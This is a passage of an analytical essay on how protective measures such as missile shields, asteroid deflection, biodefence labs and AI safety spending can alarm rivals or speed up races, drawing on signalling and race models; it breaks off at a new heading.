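Much of the case for Golden Dome does not depend on its stopping an all-out attack. In the example, a shield that stops 80 warheads is almost useless against 1,000, but it would stop the 5 to 10 warheads that might arrive on one missile launched by accident. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) gives the sizes of other attacks that advocates of a limited shield have in mind. A limited strike meant to coerce the United States might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, which the shield in the example would also stop. An unauthorised attack from one Russian submarine could involve about 100 warheads, of which 20 would get through.

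Supporters also argue that an unreliable shield can deter attacks. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* lists coercive and limited nuclear attacks among the reasons for the programme. Suppose an enemy wants to destroy a single base to frighten the United States into giving way, and the shield stops each warhead half the time. One warhead may not get through. To be 97% sure of at least one hit, the enemy must send five, and two or three will probably arrive. An attack of that size is much more likely to start the full-scale war the enemy hoped to avoid. In CSIS's view, the shield would be justified if it gave Russian and Chinese leaders one more reason not to attack.

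Protection against decapitation may even make both sides safer. A government that expects to survive a surprise attack has less need to launch its missiles at the first warning. The Atlantic Council's *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome* recommends defending only selected places, such as command posts and military bases, and argues that a shield over the whole country would make nuclear war more likely. In the example, a shield over A's silos and command posts would make it harder for B to disarm A, but all 100 of B's surviving warheads could still reach A's cities, so B would have much less reason to respond.

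It is hard to keep a limited shield from threatening a rival's second strike, because an enemy that has just lost most of its missiles can launch only a small attack. Lamb and Grego's list of attacks that advocates want to stop includes "a ragged retaliation", and a shield sized to stop one is exactly what B's planners would fear in the example. Interceptors in space are a particular problem because they are not tied to the defence of one base and their owner can launch more of them. The Atlantic Council cites Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, who thinks a limited system would be less likely to provoke an all-out arms race. This is plausible if the limits are visible and hard to exceed, but the executive order promised much more.

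### Why a useless shield might still provoke

Lamb and Grego argue that Golden Dome would be both ineffective and dangerous. A shield can be both because rivals respond to what it might do later as well as what it can do now. New missiles and submarines take years to build, so a government that waits until the shield works may leave itself exposed. A budget of hundreds of billions of dollars and a declared aim of stopping every attack are enough to make a cautious planner start building. If B doubles its arsenal in response to a shield that turns out to stop nothing, A has paid for the shield and faces twice as many warheads as before.

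The argument is weaker if B can defeat the shield with something harmless, such as decoys. Brookings' *An Iron Dome for America* notes that Russia or China could fool the defences with countermeasures or build more nuclear weapons to overwhelm them. If cheap decoys are as effective as Lamb and Grego suggest, a rival that trusts its decoys could rely on them without building more nuclear weapons. The danger comes from rivals that don't trust their decoys, or that already want more warheads and would use the shield as an excuse.

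Russia and China have objected. According to CSIS, Beijing said that Golden Dome would turn "space into a war zone", and Moscow called it "very destabilizing". Chatham House's *Trump's Golden Dome plan threatens to fuel a new arms race* (2025) says they could respond with larger arsenals or new delivery systems. But they can object without doing either, so their objections don't show that a build-up has begun.

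CSIS argues that the build-ups would continue with or without Golden Dome. China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020, and in 2021 it tested a weapon that can deliver a warhead from orbit. Russia was already developing its nuclear-powered cruise missile and nuclear torpedo. Golden Dome was announced in 2025, so it cannot have caused any of this.

However, both sides of the debate choose a convenient starting date. Lamb and Grego count from 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty. Weapons that predate Golden Dome may still be a response to earlier American defences. Nobody knows what China would have built if the United States had never returned to missile defence. China may also have been motivated by the dispute over Taiwan and a wish to rival American power. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, accepts that the new Russian and Chinese weapons came before Golden Dome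 but still expects the programme to fuel an arms race. That position seems the most defensible, though it is a forecast.

The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, so Russia can now put more warheads on its existing missiles. If it does, it will be hard to tell whether Golden Dome was the reason, because the end of the treaty could also explain it.

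Then in October a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test*. It is unclear whether the projectile hit. China had launched the satellite 14 months after Trump's order. Such a weapon probably takes longer than that to develop, so the project may well be older than Golden Dome. China has not presented it as a response to Golden Dome. American officials are concerned that such an interceptor could also attack satellites, Trevithick (2026) reports in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*. Russia and China can raise the same concern about Golden Dome.

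### Pushing asteroids away from Earth, or towards it

An asteroid, unlike a rival state, cannot react to a defence, but a government or a fanatic could misuse the means of moving it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro gave the reason in *Dangers of asteroid deflection*, a 1994 article in *Nature*: anyone who can reliably deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also direct a harmless one towards it. They supported searching for dangerous asteroids but thought it premature to develop the means of deflecting them.

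The argument depends on comparing two small probabilities. In his book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan put the chance that an impact would kill much of humanity in the next century at almost 1 in 1,000. He thought deflection technology was more likely to fall into the wrong hands in that time, whether those of leaders like Hitler and Stalin or those of careless technicians. Other estimates of the natural risk were lower. Clark Chapman and David Morrison put it at about 1 in 10,000 in a 1994 *Nature* paper.

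Simple geometry supports part of Sagan and Ostro's case. An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth will miss if something shifts its path by one Earth radius. The same shift could turn any asteroid that would have passed within two radii of the centre into an impact. A circle of two radii has four times the area of a circle of one, so for each asteroid that would hit the Earth naturally, about three harmless ones would come within reach. If the deflector can shift a path by ten radii, the number is about 120. (Earth's gravity, which bends the paths of passing objects, changes these figures somewhat.)

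Since 1994, astronomers have found most of the large asteroids whose orbits come near the Earth's. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across hits the Earth in about 1 in 6,000 centuries. By then, astronomers had found 95% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none was on course to hit. The remaining risk came from the undiscovered 5%, so Ord put the chance of an impact in the next century at about 1 in 120,000.

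This lower estimate strengthens the case against building a deflector in advance. Suppose a deflector would prevent 90% of natural impacts. If the natural risk is 1 in 1,000 per century, the deflector lowers total risk as long as the chance of catastrophic misuse is below about 1 in 1,100. If the natural risk is 1 in 120,000, the chance of misuse has to be below about 1 in 130,000. Finding an asteroid several decades before it was due to hit would also give people time to build a deflector. Waiting to build one is riskier for comets, which may arrive with little warning.

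The usual reply to Sagan and Ostro is that asteroids make terrible weapons. The attacker would have to wait years or decades for the impact while astronomers watched the asteroid change course and other countries prepared to push it back. A state that wanted to destroy an enemy could use the nuclear weapons it already had. Defenders also have the easier task, because almost any strong push will make an asteroid miss, while an attacker has to aim. These obstacles make deliberate use very unlikely, though they are less reassuring about an attacker who wants to kill everyone. Ord accepts that an impact caused by people is extremely unlikely but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

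Seth Baum, a researcher on global risks, studied a related problem in 2019, the effect of keeping nuclear explosives for use against asteroids. Such a programme might make nuclear war more likely by giving states a reason to keep or develop the explosives, or less likely by encouraging them to cooperate. Baum could not determine whether it would increase or reduce violent conflict, and he reached no overall verdict.

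NASA's DART mission was the first real test of asteroid deflection. In September 2022 a spacecraft of roughly 580 kg hit Dimorphos, which is about 150 m across and orbits a larger asteroid, at 6 km per second. The impact shortened its orbit by 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the threshold for success. NASA had chosen a target that posed no danger to the Earth, and the impact mainly changed Dimorphos's path around the larger asteroid.

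DART showed that deflection can work without nuclear explosives, but the method falls far short of the power that Sagan and Ostro feared. The impact changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. That change would move an asteroid of the same size, orbiting the Sun on its own, by one Earth radius in roughly 25 years. An asteroid 1 km across would have nearly 300 times the mass, so the same impact would take more than 7,000 years to move it as far.

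The result was also hard to predict. Rock thrown off by the impact added to the push, making it 2.2 to 4.9 times as strong as the spacecraft's momentum alone would have made it, depending on the density of Dimorphos. That uncertainty matters little to someone who only needs the asteroid to miss, but it would be a serious problem for someone trying to hit the Earth. An attacker might correct the course with further pushes, and much larger devices may follow. For now, though, DART has made protection against small asteroids more credible and done little to make large ones usable as weapons.

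### Research on dangerous pathogens

Biodefence researchers have to work with the diseases they hope to prevent. To test a vaccine against inhaled anthrax, for example, they need to grow anthrax spores and have animals inhale them. A pathogen might escape from the laboratory. The staff also learn skills that an attacker would need, and other governments may suspect the laboratory of making weapons.

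The chance of an escape grows with the number of laboratories. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident per year, a single laboratory will probably operate for decades without one, but 50 laboratories have a 63% chance of at least one accident over 20 years. Published methods pose a different problem, because they remain available even if the laboratory later closes.

Suspicion is hard to dispel because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but allows work on pathogens for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and it has no inspectorate to check which purpose a laboratory serves. A secret project that creates a new strain to test whether a vaccine can stop it may look to other countries like the first stage of a weapons programme. A rival that assumes it is one then has a reason to start its own weapons programme.

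The anthrax letters of 2001 are the clearest case of a biodefence programme apparently supplying an attack. Someone posted envelopes of anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators traced the spores to a flask he kept for vaccine tests on animals, and the department suggested that he wanted to revive support for his struggling vaccine work.

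No court tested this conclusion. A committee of the National Research Council reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. If the Justice Department was right, however, the research supplied the spores, the skill and perhaps the motive. The attack also led Congress to greatly expand biodefence spending, and many more laboratories began to handle dangerous pathogens. By 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was warning that no single agency was responsible for tracking these laboratories.

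Biodefence is still worthwhile despite this danger, because natural epidemics kill people whether or not anyone studies them, and vaccines and treatments require research on live pathogens. But better ventilation, stocks of masks and monitoring of sewage for new diseases carry little of this danger, because an attacker can learn almost nothing from them about how to make a pathogen more harmful.

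American policy concentrates on experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In May 2024 the government published a policy requiring extra review of experiments that might create or enhance a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended such funding in the United States at least until the new policy was complete. Because federal agencies can most easily control work they pay for, the order also called for a strategy to deal with privately funded research.

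These rules would probably not have covered the flask in Maryland, since growing an existing strain of anthrax for vaccine tests does not enhance it. Separate federal rules govern who may possess such pathogens and how they must store them. But Ivins had official permission to work with anthrax, and locks and background checks are much less effective against someone with authorized access.

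## What protective spending tells a rival about intentions

Other governments cannot see why a state has built a biodefence laboratory, a missile shield or a fleet, so they have to infer its reasons from what it does. The state can say that its aims are peaceful, but an aggressor would say the same, since it would gain even more from a rival that stopped preparing. Game theorists call statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up cheap talk. It works well when both sides want the same outcome, as when two captains agree by radio on which side their ships will pass, but badly when one kind of speaker, such as an aggressor, wants to be mistaken for another.

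An action that would be too expensive for an aggressor can persuade a rival when words do not. Political scientists call such an action a costly signal.

### How far a gesture should change a rival's mind

Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be an aggressor or to seek only security, and the state then scraps some of its tanks. Suppose also that 80% of states that seek only security would do this, but only 20% of aggressors would. Out of 100 such states, 40 of the 50 that seek only security would scrap tanks, and so would 10 of the 50 aggressors. The rival should now be 80% confident (40 out of 50) that the state seeks only security. If 80% of aggressors copied the gesture, 40 states of each kind would scrap tanks, and the rival's confidence should stay at 50%.

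Keeping tanks is also evidence of a state's intentions. In the first case, 10 peaceful states and 40 aggressors keep their tanks, so the rival's confidence that a state that keeps them is peaceful should fall to 20%.

A rival that starts out suspicious needs more persuading. If its belief starts at 10%, the same gesture raises it only to 31%. A second gesture of equal strength raises it to 64% and a third to 88%, if each gesture is independent evidence.

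The same arithmetic applies to buying weapons. If 60% of peaceful states and 90% of aggressors would buy a certain missile, buying it lowers a rival's belief that the buyer is peaceful from 50% to 40%. So the cost of a gesture reassures a rival only if it deters aggressors more than peaceful states. A gesture that is ruinous for both kinds of state, or trivial for both, reveals little.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

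*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs, by paying for something regardless of what happens next, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they break their word.

Suppose a government wants to show that it would fight for an ally, and sending troops costs 30. A government that values the ally at 100 may pay this to prevent an attack, but one that values it at 10 will not. The money spent on the troops is a sunk cost, though in practice the troops would also help in a war. Alternatively, the leader can promise on television to defend the ally. That costs almost nothing at the time, but voters may punish a leader who backs down.

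In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war.

Fearon's examples are mainly about threats. Promises of peace are harder to make credible, because a government that intends to break its promise may gain the most from being believed.

### Kydd's account of reassurance

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed how a peaceful state can reassure a suspicious rival. The gesture must be safe enough for a state that seeks only security to make, but too risky for an aggressor to copy. His central condition is that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve cooperation.

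Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version with numbers. Two states each decide whether to cooperate, see what the other did, and then decide again. In the second round their payoffs are:

| | Both cooperate | It exploits the other | Neither cooperates | The other exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that seeks only security | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Aggressor | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

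First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by the stakes, α. Let t be the probability that the other state seeks only security. Suppose peaceful states cooperate in the first round and aggressors do not, so each side can then tell which type the other is.

Cooperating first lowers an aggressor's payoff by exactly α, whichever kind of state it faces. But it also lets the aggressor fool a peaceful state and exploit it in the second round, which gains the aggressor 2t on average. An aggressor therefore won't cooperate first if α is greater than 2t.

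A peaceful state also gains 2t on average, from later cooperation with another peaceful state. But it expects to lose less from its first-round gesture. It loses α if the other state is an aggressor and gains α if the other is peaceful, so its expected loss is α(1 − t) − αt, or α(1 − 2t). It makes the gesture if this loss is less than 2t.

When trust (t) is one third, the gesture works for stakes between 0.67 and 2. Some stakes work no matter how low trust is, which is Kydd's answer to those who think that states must always assume the worst. But the range becomes very narrow as trust falls, running from 0.20 to 0.25 at t = 0.1, so a government that slightly misjudges its rival's suspicion may choose a gesture that is too small to persuade or too risky to make.

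Offensive realists, who think states can almost never trust each other's intentions, call this a "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that suitable gestures exist in practice. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all students, who played for small sums of money. The computer assigned each player peaceful or aggressive payoffs and told players only the odds that their partner was peaceful.

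Peaceful pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's theory predicts. Peaceful players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative gestures at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But reassurance worked less well than the theory predicts. When trust was low, 60 to 80% of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, not governments facing a possible invasion, but governments seem unlikely to find the problem easier, since nobody tells them the odds or the payoffs.

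### Gorbachev's force reductions

In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 soldiers. This was about 10% of the total, and the cuts included 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks in Eastern Europe (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The plan did not depend on Western cuts. When reporters asked whether he wanted anything in return, he said he hoped that the United States and the Europeans would "take certain steps" (*Gorbachev to Cut Troops*, Los Angeles Times, 1988).

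Savranskaya and Blanton (2008) collected documents from both sides in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*. They conclude that Gorbachev wanted to build trust with the incoming George H. W. Bush administration by addressing the West's main fear, Soviet superiority in conventional forces.

The gesture fits Kydd's description fairly well. Tanks in Eastern Europe would have been very useful for attacking the West, so an aggressor should have been reluctant to give them up. The Soviet Union could also take the risk, because its conventional forces in Europe would still exceed NATO's after the cuts, according to Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. But sceptics could argue that an aggressor could have taken the same risk.

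The main alternative explanation for the cuts is economic weakness. In November, Gorbachev told his colleagues that the country was spending over twice as much as the United States on the military, and that publishing the figures would wreck his foreign policy. Doug MacEachin, who ran Soviet analysis at the CIA, had predicted that Gorbachev would have to reduce the military's share of resources. But he still dismissed talk of very large cuts as unfounded in testimony to senators that began minutes before the speech. The cuts were not evidence of peaceful intentions if an aggressor with the same economic problems would have made them too.

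Economic weakness explains why Gorbachev cut military spending better than it explains which forces he cut. A government that was merely short of money could have offered to withdraw its tanks in exchange for Western reductions, which American intelligence agencies thought Moscow would prefer. Gorbachev withdrew them unilaterally, giving up a bargaining chip as well as some ability to attack. So the kind of forces he cut, and the way he cut them, were probably better evidence of his intentions than the number of soldiers.

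Even this did not convince Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, who thought the Soviets would use the good feeling to weaken Western resolve. He had some reason to worry. The National Security Archive (2018) reports that senior Italian officials complained to Paul Nitze that a diminishing sense of threat would make defence spending harder to maintain.

More evidence followed in 1989, when Soviet forces let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. In a later book, Kydd argued that Gorbachev's series of steps eventually persuaded even the most suspicious observers. The order of events supports him, but the Soviet Union was also getting weaker throughout. If weakness explains every step, several steps are hardly better evidence than one. Savranskaya and Blanton blame Bush's caution for losing at least a year of possible arms reductions, though they could read Soviet documents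 that his advisers had not seen.

### Promising restraint with advanced AI

Gorbachev gave up part of an existing advantage. Promises about power that a state does not yet have are harder to make credible. Patell and Guest (2026) consider this problem for the United States in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They worry that other governments may come to believe that advanced AI will let the United States destroy them as independent states, and may attack first to prevent it. They stress that AI may never give the United States this advantage, but a government could start a war over a mistaken fear. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI made this easy.

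Sunk costs are a poor way to demonstrate restraint. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a restrained United States and 50 to an aggressive one, which could go on to dominate its adversaries. If the signal costs 10, both would pay. If it costs 30, only the aggressive one would pay, even though the signal is meant to show restraint.

Tying hands looks better in principle. A penalty of 40 for breaking the promise leaves a restrained government no worse off. An aggressive government would get only 10 from breaking the promise (50 − 40), but 20 from keeping it. Both kinds of government now have reason to keep the promise, though a rival can't tell from the penalty which kind has made it.

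It is hard to find a penalty large enough to deter a government from breaking its promise. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might be unable to punish a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift" problem. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which a government's aims change. A new president may want different things, or the same president may become more ambitious once domination looks possible.

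One of the more speculative proposals is for the United States to place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise not to seek domination. This does not depend on voters or on foreign governments' goodwill. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and economic growth driven by AI might make a sum that looks enormous today seem small later.

The United States could instead try to make domination technically impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Refusing to design weapons might also not be enough, because an AI system doing ordinary research could produce inventions with military uses or help build a successor without the restriction.

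Adversaries would then have to verify that the American systems they knew about could not or would not help to dominate them, and that no other powerful systems existed. To check a known system, inspectors might need information that American developers want to keep secret. Anyone with a copy of the model might also be able to remove its restrictions with few resources after the inspection. Ruling out unknown systems could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States, which is much more intrusive than examining one model.

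Patell and Guest are more hopeful when adversaries are unsure that they face a threat at all. Suppose an adversary would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance of being dominated. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could make domination possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get there first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use its advantage. Multiplying these gives 24%, so the adversary attacks. The United States can prevent the attack by reducing the adversary's last estimate from 80% to 65%, which lowers the total to 19.5%. If the adversary were certain that AI could make domination possible and that the United States would get there first, the United States would have to reduce the last estimate to 20%.

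One suggestion is to combine several measures, such as sustained diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave. Each might be too weak alone, but a combination is more convincing if the measures could fail for different reasons. Adding more measures helps little if a future president could quickly cancel them all.

### The mixed messages of safety spending

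Spending on safety is often harder to interpret than a troop withdrawal. If a government greatly increases its spending on testing and guarding an advanced technology, a rival may conclude that the government is cautious and worry less. But the government could also be spending more because it is confident that the technology will soon be powerful enough to need guarding, or because it is afraid after a bad accident. A suspicious rival may even think the safety work hides a weapons programme, as governments have suspected of biodefence laboratories.

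Suppose a rival thinks there is a 25% chance that another government is near a breakthrough. Governments near a breakthrough would increase protective spending 80% of the time, and others 20% of the time. Of 100 governments, 20 would be close and spend more, and 15 would spend more without being close. On seeing the increase, the rival should therefore raise its estimate from 25% to 57% (20 out of 35). The rival may then speed up its own work, even if it is convinced that the other government is peaceful.

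Secrecy can have the same effect. American physicists began withholding their results on nuclear fission around 1940 to keep them from Germany. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet bomb.

### When knowing a rival's capability calms a race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when competitors learn how capable their rivals are. An earlier version was titled *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In the model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is x − s. The winner uses the technology and avoids disaster with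 probability s.

Each state gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them. If a state is ahead in performance by d, it wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md))

Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race, which is low when luck matters a lot and high when everyone knows what needs doing and the stronger competitor almost always wins. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20.

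Suppose the two states know that they are equally capable. A small increase in safety raises a state's payoff in the half of cases where it wins, but lowers its chance of winning by m/4 per unit. Losing the race instead of winning it costs the state s − (1 − η)s, or ηs. The best choice is where the two effects balance:

1/2 = (m/4) × ηs, so s = 2/(ηm)

If this exceeds 1, both states choose full safety. Sacrificing safety is more tempting when the race is more decisive. With η = 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero when m is 2, 56% when m is 5 and 89% when m is 20.

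A known gap in capability changes the result. Solving the model for m = 5 and η = 0.9 gives:

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 50% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 70% | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 84% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 98% | 1% |

The leader makes the race safer here because its lead allows it to be careful. The laggard remains reckless but rarely wins. This is less reassuring if the loser later uses its own version of the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety has more effect on the overall risk.

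If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot tell whether the race is close. More capable states choose more safety because they expect to be ahead, and most of the danger comes from races between two weak states. Revealing capabilities therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, average risk is lower with public knowledge than with secrecy when m is below 6, and higher when m is above 6.

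This qualifies an earlier result by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who found that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a bitter race more dangerous. They assumed that the competitor with the best performance always wins, which corresponds to an infinite m. Even then, the result depends on how much capabilities vary. With η = 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 3, the formulas for this case give a 27% chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 13% when they are private. If capabilities are spread between 0 and 1, the chance is 63% when they are public and 65% when they are private, so secrecy no longer helps.

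The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate it with four cases, including the space race, in which the United States sped up after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close contest. They also discuss long-range missiles, which the United States built quickly in the late 1950s, when its Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles to its 40, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000. In the model, a leader that discovers such a large gap should become more relaxed, so something else must have driven much of the build-up.

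### What this implies for disclosing safety tests

The model covers information about capability and does not include safety tests, but many safety tests also reveal capability. For example, a test of whether an AI system can break into computer networks measures risk to the public, but competitors can also use the score to judge the developer's progress. If the model is right, publishing the score is most likely to do harm when the leading developers are close and small advantages decide the race. It is more likely to help when one developer is far ahead or success depends heavily on luck.

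This is a reason for developers to be careful about what they publish, not to keep everything secret. They could publish their test methods and safeguards, which others can copy, and give detailed capability scores only to an independent examiner. Even a published pass or fail reveals something. A refusal to publish may too, because if developers normally announce good results, competitors will notice when one of them announces nothing.

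The model also leaves out most of the reasons for disclosing tests. Its states always know how dangerous their own choices are, and no customer, regulator or voter can make them choose more safety. A real test may reveal a danger the developer had missed, or lead a government to delay a release. Those benefits could easily outweigh some extra competition, though in a very close race that competition might also leave everyone less time to fix the problems the tests reveal.

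## How AI safety work affects the speed of competitors

When one AI developer spends more on safety, its competitors may move faster or slower, even if they learn nothing about its intentions from the spending. Safety work can allow a developer to deploy a system that was previously too risky. Methods invented for safety may also make AI systems more capable or easier to sell. And people who worry about safety sometimes found their own company, which gives existing developers another competitor.

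### A race in which precautions take time

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the basic model of such a race in 2016. It is the same as the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues but without luck, so the developer with the best performance always wins. As before, a developer's level of safety, s, slows it down by s and is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses e for the enmity between developers, so a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e to a developer.

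If the developers know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, and would then get about s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is greater than e. With e = 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, and a tie gives no chance.

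More competitors make a large lead less likely. With e = 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 3, the chance of disaster rises from the earlier 27% for two developers to 37% for three, 51% for five and 70% for ten.

If safety research halves the time that precautions take, overtaking the leader means giving up twice as much safety, so the leader can maintain a safety level of s = 2Δ/e. Faster precautions never increase the risk in this race, although they don't reduce it when the two best developers are tied. But these developers cannot wait or choose to build a less powerful system than they could. A developer that can do either may be doing so already, and safety research may persuade it to move sooner or build a more powerful system.

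### When developers hold back

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study competing states that can wait to deploy a technology and that face a safety-performance trade-off, a choice between a more capable version and a safer one. They conclude that if competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or even reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

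A simpler example than theirs shows why. Two equal developers can each deploy a modest system, which has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, or a powerful one, which is riskier but always beats a modest one. If they deploy the same kind, each has a 50% chance of winning. Each developer's payoff is -100 if there is a disaster, -30 if its rival wins, and 0 if it wins.

If both developers deploy modest systems, each expects to lose 2 + 0.98 × 15 = 16.7. A developer that switches to the powerful system is certain to win unless there is a disaster, so it gains by switching once that system's risk falls below 16.7%. Its rival then has to follow. If the developers are more hostile, so that each counts a rival's victory as a loss of 60, the threshold rises to 31.4%.

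| Disaster risk of the powerful system | Overall risk if a rival's victory costs 30 | Overall risk if a rival's victory costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 25% | 2% | 25% |
| 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

With the less hostile pair, research that cuts the powerful system's risk from 25% to 15% raises the overall risk from 2% to 15%, because both developers switch to that system from the modest one. If neither had reacted, the risk would have stayed at 2%, so the response factor is 7.5. After the switch, every further improvement lowers the overall risk, but it returns to 2% only when the powerful system is as safe as the modest one. With the more hostile pair, the same research lowers the overall risk from 25% to 15%, as intended, because both developers were already using the powerful system.

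Enmity therefore never makes the race safer in this example, but it can make safety research more reliably useful. In Trammell's model, safety falls and recovers in a similar way for a single operator with no rival.

The example assumes that the developers stay with modest systems as long as neither gains by switching first. Even at a risk of 40%, a developer that was sure its rival would deploy the powerful system would deploy it too, since holding back would only let the rival win.

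The sudden jump in risk occurs because the developers can choose between only two systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which they choose from a continuous range. In that model, a breakthrough that everyone can use may leave the deployed systems as risky as before, because developers turn the whole gain into performance. The risk ends up higher only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and the rule for who wins takes a particular form. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

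Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also ask what a developer does when it is behind. Suppose the leader is about to win safely, but the laggard can cut corners for a 40% chance of winning and a 15% chance of disaster. With the costs used above, the laggard's expected loss from cutting corners is 15 plus 45% of the cost of a rival's victory, so it gambles if that cost is above about 27. If cutting corners gives it only a 10% chance of winning, it gambles only if the cost is above 60. They find that when hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. Otherwise the laggard waits, and uses the risky technology only if it catches up. So a leader that slows down to work on safety might make a desperate rival less likely to gamble, or might bring a rival that had given up back into the race.

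### Making it cheaper to wait

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more hopeful account. In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. The firms are safe as long as the most capable system stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing.

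Firms that pace give up less when safety research moves quickly. Suppose profits grow by 5% a year if both firms race, and the risk of disaster is constant above the threshold. If the threshold rises at a fifth of full speed, profits grow by 1% a year if they pace, so racing adds 4 percentage points. Both firms then prefer joint racing only if the yearly risk is below about 4%. If the threshold rises at four-fifths of full speed, racing adds only 1 point, and both firms prefer joint racing only if the yearly risk is below about 1%.

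But safety research can also lower the danger above the threshold without raising the threshold, and in the same model this favours racing. With the slower threshold, cutting the yearly risk from 5% to 3% makes it more profitable for firms to all race than to all pace themselves. Firms that had been advancing at no risk might then accept a risk of 3% a year. Research that extends the range of safe systems is therefore much less likely to backfire than research that makes unsafe systems somewhat less dangerous.

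Even with very fast safety progress, each firm could still race because the other does. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, which is an argument against secrecy here, even though secrecy may calm other kinds of race.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that more precise safety testing can make premature release either more or less likely. They consider two firms with similar technologies that choose between releasing a product now and testing it first. Releasing early wins customers and reveals whether the product is safe. When tests are poor, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from what happens. But if tests reveal more than the rival's experience would, the firm loses that reason to wait, and a rival's early release becomes a reason to hurry.

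### Cheaper computing power

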